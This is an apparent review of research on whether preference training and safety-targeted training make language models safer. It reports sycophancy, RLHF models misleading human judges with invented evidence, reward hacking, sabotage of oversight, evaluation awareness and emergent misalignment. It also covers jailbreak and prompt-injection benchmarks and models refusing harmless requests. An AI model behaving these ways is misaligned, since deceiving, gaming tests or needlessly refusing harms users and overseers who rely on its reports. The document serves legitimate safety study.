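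Much of their disagreement is about whether supervised training on good conversations would have produced an equally successful product. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and which an outsider guessed had not been trained with RLHF. This is weak evidence because the chatbot also differed from ChatGPT in other ways, such as having access to web search. The estimates in weeks are personal guesses, and neither side converted them into an amount of harm. The speed argument would count against the net-harm claim only with evidence of how much sooner preference training brings dangerous systems and how much worse off people are for having less time to prepare.

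## Experiments with general preference training on language models

To see how often general preference training reduces harm in practice, researchers measure a model, train it on broad human preferences, then measure it again. In the main studies so far, people clearly preferred the trained models, but the results for safety and trustworthiness were mixed.

### InstructGPT

The best-known comparison, now mainly of historical interest, is from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues compared the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with an InstructGPT of the same size. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT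 at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned preferences peculiar to the contractors who trained it.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

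The effect on toxicity depended on what the prompt asked for. When it asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. These results support the claim that alignment makes models safer on ordinary requests only when users ask for respectful text. The result for toxic prompts is also an early measurement of the misuse problem that OpenAI acknowledged at the time.

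In the same test, the supervised model, which had learned only from example answers, was the least toxic, but contractors ranked its outputs lowest. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its answers were very short or broken. Very short answers rarely offend anyone, so a model can score low on toxicity because its answers are useless.

InstructGPT was not clearly less biased than GPT-3. The tests used pairs of sentences that an unbiased model should rate as equally likely. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, and it scored as more biased when told to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the instructed models were more certain of their choices whether or not those choices fitted a stereotype, so the higher bias score may partly reflect greater certainty rather than more prejudice.

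OpenAI ran the general preference training behind these results carefully, screening its contractors and telling them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Even so, InstructGPT often answered as if false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, attributing one to "some experts", and then added that no hard evidence supported any of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

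### Four open models, tested at each stage

Li and colleagues tested the effect on trustworthiness more directly, using public models and data. They started with four models that had only learned to predict text: Meta's Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). They trained these models on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" (HH) dataset.

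Li and colleagues first trained each model with SFT on the answers raters had preferred. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with PPO and another with DPO. They tested the models before training, after SFT and at the end, so they could see which step caused each change. The table gives the overall changes, averaged over the four models and both methods.

| Aspect | What the test counted | Overall change | Stage that caused it |
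|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Failures to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | Down 31% | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of each prompt | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Up 150% | Mostly SFT |
| Truthfulness | Correct answers to 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% | Mostly SFT |
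| Privacy | Personal details revealed despite a request to protect them | Leakage up 12% | Mostly PPO or DPO |

The percentages in the table are relative, so the absolute changes give a better idea of the size of the effects. In the ethics test, the models failed to recognise 56.8% of the wrong actions before training, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The relative falls are 33% and 29%, which average to the table's 31%. Answering "yes" or "no" by coin toss would miss 50%, so the models began slightly worse than chance, and after training they still missed more than a third. The bias score rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, which means the models agreed with fewer than about 460 of the biased statements before training and more than 920 after it.

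How much the changes in truthfulness and privacy matter depends on the starting level. If a model answered 40% of the questions correctly, a relative fall of 25% would take it to 30%. That would be a serious loss, because each question had four or five options and guessing would score 20–25%. If a model leaked half of the private details, a relative rise of 12% would take it to 56%.

The two training stages can have opposite effects on toxicity. An automatic detector gave high toxicity scores to 5.7% of the preferred answers in the training data and 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT copies the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO learn from the contrast within each pair, and the more toxic answer was usually the rejected one. Li and colleagues think this is why toxicity rose slightly after SFT and then fell. The general preference data did penalise toxicity, but the effect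 was too weak to produce a net improvement.

### What the tests counted as failure

The bias and ethics results are harder to interpret than they look, because both tests used yes-or-no questions. In the bias test, the model had to answer whether it agreed with a stereotype, and "yes" counted as a failure. In the ethics test, it had to answer whether an action was morally wrong, and "yes" was always correct because every action in the test was wrong.

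A model that simply learned to say "yes" more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical, even if its views of social groups and of right and wrong had not changed. Li and colleagues found this pattern, so the largest loss in their study (bias) and the only clear gain (ethics) could partly reflect the same change. They suggest that bias rose because of sycophancy, since training on helpfulness data teaches a model to go along with what users say. But they interpret the ethics result as a sign that the preference data fit this aspect of trustworthiness best.

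More balanced questions would show whether a model had become more prejudiced or only more agreeable. A more prejudiced model would accept stereotypes and reject statements that contradict them, while a model that was only more agreeable would accept both. Similarly, adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the model had learned to recognise wrongdoing or called everything wrong. Agreeing with a user's slur is still a fault if it comes from a general habit of agreeing, but that habit needs a different remedy from prejudice and is weak evidence about whether the model would bring up stereotypes unprompted.

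The privacy test has a similar weakness. In the example Li and colleagues print, an instruction says that phone numbers are private, and the user then lists several people's numbers and asks for one of them back. Answering breaks the instruction but gives the user no new information. The test mainly measures whether the latest request overrides an earlier rule. Such an override would matter in a product where the rule protects somebody else's data. This reading also fits the finding that PPO and DPO caused most of the leakage, since comparisons of helpfulness reward answers that do what the user has just asked.

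The truthfulness result doesn't depend on "yes" answers, but it seems to contradict InstructGPT's improvement on the same set of questions. InstructGPT wrote its own answers, while the smaller models chose from a list. InstructGPT was also at least 25 times larger, and OpenAI told its contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. General preference training therefore has no fixed effect on truthfulness, and what raters are told to value may matter as much as the training algorithm.

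Li and colleagues used one dataset and models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They expected larger models to behave similarly because earlier research had found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy. That is weak evidence, since a larger model might learn something different from the same comparisons. The models had also never been trained as assistants, so the study shows what happens when developers first turn a text predictor into a chatbot, not what another round of preference training would do to a modern chatbot.

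*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tested newer models that developers had trained with GRPO to solve reasoning problems, rewarding success at the task. Under ordinary instructions, toxicity was 31.4%, compared with 17.7% for the instruction-tuned baseline models, and bias worsened more than it did after supervised training. The models also refused harmless ethics questions too often. The training didn't use human preferences, so this is not a replication of Li and colleagues, but it suggests that traits the reward leaves out can get worse whatever the reward measures.

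### Why raters reward agreement

If sycophancy explains part of these results, the raters' choices may have caused it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first showed that the behaviour was common in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user said they liked it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

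To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined the helpfulness part of the HH dataset, which Li and colleagues later used. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model based on these labels predicted the raters' choices with 71% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

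Raters also find it harder to reward the truth when they don't know it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote answers that corrected them, along with highly persuasive answers that endorsed them. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the persuasive falsehood, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

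Using that reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the model less often adopted wrong answers that users had suggested. During reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more flattering feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed too.

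The strongest challenge to blaming the raters comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with users is often right, because users make true claims too. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human labels in about 92% of test cases. The datasets were HH; Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which gathers comparisons from people in five countries.

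| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin for agreement on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was modest in HH and Chatbot Arena and almost absent in Community Alignment. It was often strongest where the user was right. In HH, for example, the margin in favor of agreement was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that raters simply like flattery, is too broad. They add that data full of valid claims could still teach a model that agreeing is rewarded in general.

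A modest preference can nevertheless have a large effect once a model is trained on it. Where the two answers in an HH pair differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 points of reward. If nothing else distinguished the answers, ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by

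$$e^{0.35/0.1} \approx 33$$

This example illustrates the upper end of the possible effect and is not a forecast, because real answers differ in many other ways and real training falls short of the ideal. But it shows why a small margin in the data can't rule out a large change in the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the margins but did not train models on these three datasets. Shapira and colleagues scored answers with trained reward models and found a tilt towards the user's mistake on a large minority of prompts. That tilt is enough to increase sycophancy on those prompts, according to the covariance result.

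The difference between datasets may depend on who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistaken belief in a prompt will prefer an answer that confirms it. Chatbot Arena raters judge answers to their own prompts, and the dataset's large margin on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But HH had the larger margin overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways, including which models wrote the answers.

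These findings complicate the explanation of Li and colleagues' bias result. Stereotypes are invalid claims about people, and HH raters barely favoured agreement in the closest category in the table. Most of the rise in bias also came from SFT, which copies preferred answers without comparing them with rejected ones. The models may have picked up the compliant tone of assistant conversations, regardless of which answers the raters chose. Running SFT on the rejected answers instead would help to settle this. If agreement with stereotypes rose just as much, the raters' preferences would not be the main cause.

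Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than that of models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately searched for values likely to increase agreement, and values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so the experiment shows that well-meant instructions can encourage sycophancy but not that they usually do.

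### Wrong answers that convince people

Sycophantic answers appeal to a rater's wish for agreement. Training might also make wrong answers more convincing, so that raters miss the errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people in two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Judges had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. They received bonuses for judging correctly and did not know whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

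One of the reward models for the story questions was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, so training against it is a test of general preference training. After this training, judges approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers, although its accuracy hardly improved. Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Judges accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers from before training as correct, and 70.2% of those from after. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, but the reward there came from passing two simple tests, used as a stand-in for human judgment.

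The trained model was better at defending its mistakes. It invented relevant-sounding evidence, such as statistics. It also argued consistently for the wrong option, whereas the earlier model sometimes contradicted itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the checks that judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier model's programs and still made more errors.

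Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the experiment's code and found serious faults, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories off early, and about 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

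They then repeated the training for the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both models the full stories, using a newer language model and making some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of the truth. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text made a large difference. They lacked the computing power to test every change separately, and they did not repeat the study with human judges.

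Wen defended the missing text on the grounds that human judges in an earlier study had not seen whole stories either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to help them. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in released products. (The best-known case of a product that learned to please too much is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.) They object that the original experiment can't show how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading behaviour.

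The human measurements are still informative, but about a narrower set of conditions. People accepted more wrong answers after the training, but the training gave the model no practical way to learn the right ones, so persuasion was the easiest thing to improve. Something similar could happen whenever raters judge an answer about a document they have not read or a field they do not know. The corrected experiment suggests that the same method can make a model more accurate when raters and reward models can check the facts. Wen and colleagues' own control also supports this, since accuracy improved and the model misled judges far less often when they rewarded actual correctness.

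*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that satisfaction and honesty can move in opposite directions. It measured four kinds of misleading language in models before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements that create a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the starting model. In the paper's marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language also became more common, which satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown.

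### How stable judgments of harm are

The problem so far is that raters reward something other than safety. Asking them about harm directly would help only if their answers were reliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets of 0 to 100 ratings for cases where the same person had judged the same or nearly the same material more than once. PRISM records how much people liked a model's answers, and PluriHarms records how harmful 100 people found various prompts.

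One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but rated the same request zero when it was worded more technically. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, their harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues found that even people who had passed attention checks were inconsistent, and that a rater's background was a poor predictor of inconsistency.

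These errors leaned in one direction, so averaging many ratings would not cancel them out as well as it would random errors. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, so a safety label can depend on which raters a developer keeps.

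Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards permissiveness, but the scale's upper limit may explain part of it. Raters who score nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, because they can't go much higher and have little reason to go lower. Those who use the whole scale have more chances to be inconsistent, and their average will be lower. Filtering would then favour strict raters, who are not necessarily more accurate. Comparing both groups' ratings with expert judgments of the same prompts would show which ratings to trust more.

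The practical effect on trained models is still unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether a reward model improves when it learns only from consistent raters, and PluriHarms had people rate the harmfulness of prompts, whereas most preference data compare answers. Comparing two answers may be easier than giving one prompt a number. But preference datasets often lack the safeguard of averaging. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons for InstructGPT, so if that person would have chosen differently on another day, the data would not show it. Having the same contractors judge a small sample of pairs twice would let developers estimate how often this happens.

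## Experiments with training aimed at safety

General preference training had mixed effects on harm. The strongest experimental evidence that alignment makes models safer comes from two 2026 studies of training aimed at safety, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Both found improvements on safety tests that were not used in the training.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether a small amount of safety-targeted training would improve a model's behaviour well beyond the training examples. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and corrigibility, and twelve domains, such as health, law, education and engineering. A language model wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one domain. The researchers steered it towards hard cases, with conflicting interests or uncertain facts, where neither eager help nor a flat refusal would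 be a good answer.

Each conversation had its own rubric, a list of what a good answer should do and avoid. In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. The rubric rewards an answer that plainly retracts the claim, invents no new citations, explains how weak the evidence is and offers only statements the user can check.

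The researchers trained one model by reinforcement learning on a mix of 95% standard data and 5% trait conversations. They trained a baseline from the same starting model on standard data only, using the same amount of computing power so that extra training alone could not explain a gain.

On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 out of 1 and the baseline scored 0.406. This was expected because the training rewarded those traits. Results from 53 evaluations built independently by other researchers and other OpenAI teams are more informative. These evaluations covered deception, health advice and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of the 53, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all of them. After a correction for the number of tests,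 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant, and the other 20 evaluations showed no clear difference. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, so they do not show how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a control model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. On ten representative evaluations, the control model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Because both models trained on the same conversations, the difference must have come from the reward. A helpfulness reward is not quite the same as human comparisons of answers, but the result fits the theory, since a helpfulness score does not necessarily rank harmful answers below harmless ones.

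A model might also behave better only because it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues separately analyzed the 16 evaluations, out of 53, that used prompts from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of the 16, and its average gain across them was 3.6 points. This implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37, roughly three times as large. Models may have had less room to improve on real prompts, or artificial prompts may exaggerate the benefit. In either case, 3.6 points is the better estimate for everyday use, although it measures the quality of outputs, not harm to the people who received them.

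Training could also teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. On three tests, the researchers had a second model monitor the first one's reasoning for misbehaviour. The monitor detected it at least as well after trait training as in the baseline, which is evidence that trait training did not teach the model to hide misbehaviour in reasoning that a monitor can read.

### Training on health alone

The main experiment is a weak test of generalisation because its training data were so varied. One of the twelve domains was AI and alignment research, so some training conversations may have resembled the tests. A model could improve on a deception test because it was trained on something similar.

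Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore ran a narrower experiment. They replaced 5% of the standard data with conversations solely about health, rewarded beneficial behaviour in them, and tested the model on 19 evaluations outside health. The model did better than the baseline on 17. Fourteen gains and one loss were statistically significant, and the average improvement was 11.3 points. The table shows four of the results, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score.

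| Evaluation outside health | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

Health conversations don't teach a model how to handle a coding task that it cannot solve honestly, so surface similarity is a poor explanation for the first row. The two situations may still have something in common. Admitting that a medical citation can't be verified and admitting that a program doesn't work both take honesty about one's own failures. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this, and treat it as their main hypothesis: a few broad tendencies may lie behind many kinds of good behaviour. (Their other evidence for this is that models' scores on different alignment tests are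 weakly correlated.)

They also ran the reverse experiment, leaving health and science out of the trait conversations. The resulting model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including some that used rubrics written by physicians.

### Harmful training can spread too

The idea for the health-only experiment came from a more worrying discovery in 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely, the effect is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course, so the code's apparent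 purpose mattered more than the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause it. In an example from OpenAI, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance was asked for quick ways to make money, and its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

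Safety-targeted training depends on data that may contain mistakes. If good behaviour in one domain can spread to others, bad behaviour that slips into the data might spread too. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and raters are most likely to miss the subtle errors.

Other results from Wang and colleagues make the danger look smaller for ordinary training. When they mixed correct and incorrect answers, the effect depended on the share of incorrect ones. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, although it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. The damage was also easy to repair. Further training on about 200 good examples completely removed the misalignment caused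 by training on insecure code.

Models with earlier safety training became about as misaligned as models without it when both were given supervised training on wrong answers. When reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers instead, the safety-trained models became less misaligned than the others.

### Why narrow training spreads

The best-known explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text, and that later training on harmful examples strengthens the villainous ones. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on wrong answers and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Suppressing this pattern reduced the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces similar patterns in open models to web pages with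 stories of villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking such a pattern during harmful training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. On this view, OpenAI's trait training may have worked by strengthening a well-behaved character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this explanation. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the model's internal representation. After training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers; the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical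 advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment, though an overall change of character should not depend so much on format.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a third explanation, that training more easily produces a model that behaves badly in general than one that behaves badly on only one task, because the general solution fits the training data better and is more stable. This is compatible with either of the other two explanations.

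The dispute affects how widely we should expect safety training to work. If training changes a model's character, good behaviour learned from health data should carry over to almost all other prompts. If the effect instead depends on how similar a prompt is to the training data, it should fade on unfamiliar prompts, which may include the unusual situations where safety matters most. Researchers could test this by checking whether the gains from health-only training shrink as prompts move further from health.

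How easily the harm spreads also varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, average scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models were not clearly safer. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but the training method changed only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, which may explain its result. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

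Domingues and colleagues found that a single score can hide which behaviour has changed. Among pairs of trained models with the same result on a widely used eight-question test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Tests of safety training also need to measure each behaviour separately, since the overall score could improve while one kind of harm increases.

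### Whether the gains persist

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested persistence, their term for whether good behaviour survives attempts to undo it. In the first test, they instructed the model before each conversation to act as a particular kind of adviser. The table gives average scores over five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Instruction | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
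| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful instructions did much less damage to the trait-trained model than to the baseline. The helpful instruction improved both models by about the same amount, so trait training had not made the model ignore instructions in general. Because the baseline had the same amount of training, the difference in damage is good evidence for the pressure claim, but only over a small range. The instructions were fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would keep trying new ones, and every evaluation was in a field that the training had covered.

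In the second test, the researchers trained the models further on bad medical advice. Both became much worse at health questions, but the harm spread much less beyond health in the trait-trained model. It lost 0.07 points on questions about alignment and 0.08 on general misalignment, compared with 0.46 and 0.36 for the other model.

Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the cause of this second result is uncertain. They compared the trait-trained model with a model that had not yet been through any reinforcement learning, rather than with the baseline from the main experiment. A large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change. Giving the original baseline the same bad medical advice would show how much of the protection came from the traits. The researchers also warn that training that fixes good traits in place could do the same for bad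 ones.

### AI agents as safety researchers

The OpenAI study tested one training recipe against many kinds of failure, whereas the Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), searched for the best recipe for each. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, to correct ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

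For each failure, the search went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
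5. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the agents shared their scores before trying again.

This went on for up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped improving. Repeatedly changing a method to raise a score is called hill-climbing. The score for each benchmark $b$ was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

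$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, for example, gives a geometric mean of 43% and an ordinary average of 63%. If the score on any one benchmark failed to improve, the overall score was zero.

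According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, with sycophancy at the bottom of that range. The sycophancy results also depended on the training method. Agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning never closed more than 6% of the sycophancy gap, even when they could build any training data they liked. Chen and colleagues ran each version of that comparison only once.

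Chen and colleagues ran three further tests to check whether the models had learned more than how to pass the benchmarks. First, they used an additional benchmark for each failure, which the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Second, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the trained model for up to five turns, and the trained model's worst behaviour is scored. The trained models did better on almost every failure and length of conversation. Third, they tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the methods still worked. The Petri test is the most convincing of the three, because they had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to audit.

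They also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety. These researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%, although the best human idea came much closer. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The results provide evidence about how quickly good training methods can be found, but little about how safe the resulting models are.

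### What higher benchmark scores leave unproved

Training against a benchmark can exploit its flaws, just as training against a reward model can. Chen and colleagues measured this by having some agents optimise for a single benchmark. One team closed 71% of the gap on its prompt-injection benchmark, but its model closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and did worse than the untrained model on a third. Similarly, three teams working on jailbreaks made almost no average gain on the benchmarks they had not optimised for. A good score on one safety benchmark may therefore mean little if developers trained with that benchmark in mind.

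Using several benchmarks at once helped, but only up to a point. On Petri's audit scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the benchmark rankings lowered this to 5.4 and the top method lowered it to 5.7, so the top method's higher benchmark scores made no visible difference in the audit. The worst method that still counted as an improvement on the benchmarks made the model less safe, raising its deception score to 8.1.

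Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing this audit score, so the result is weaker evidence than a score from an audit not used in the search. Claude models also did both the research and the auditing in the main experiments, and could share blind spots.

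This method can't address harms that are too new or rare to have a benchmark, because the agents need one to optimise against. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through. The study supports the ordinary-request claim for ten known failures, and its jailbreak and prompt-injection results support the pressure claim for known types of attack. It did not measure harm to users or total harm.

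### Needless refusals and other costs

Refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe, because a model that refuses everything passes any test that only counts harmful answers. When the agents optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, some of their models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that fell below 58% on this measure.

Two searches, each lasting a week, measured the trade-off more closely. They tackled ten kinds of harm together, using models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. A method could pass only if it did not significantly increase needless refusals. On the smaller model, the best method that passed had a combined safety score of 21.6 out of 100, while the best one that failed scored 48.0. For self-harm, the passing method closed 13% of the gap and the failing method closed 58%. Of the 73 methods rejected in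 that search, 69 had increased needless refusals.

The rejected method's rating for needless refusals was still low, at 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.05 for the method that passed. Some developers might accept the extra refusals for so large a gain in safety. The choice depends on how much harm a needless refusal does, which varies with the product. A refusal may do far more harm to a nurse asking about a drug interaction than to someone who wants help with a short story.

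OpenAI's trait training also increased refusals. In everyday conversations, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not say how many of the additional refusals were needless. On the alignment evaluations, where refusing is more often right, the rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. The largest increase, from 7% to 40%, was in tests of emotional reliance on the model.

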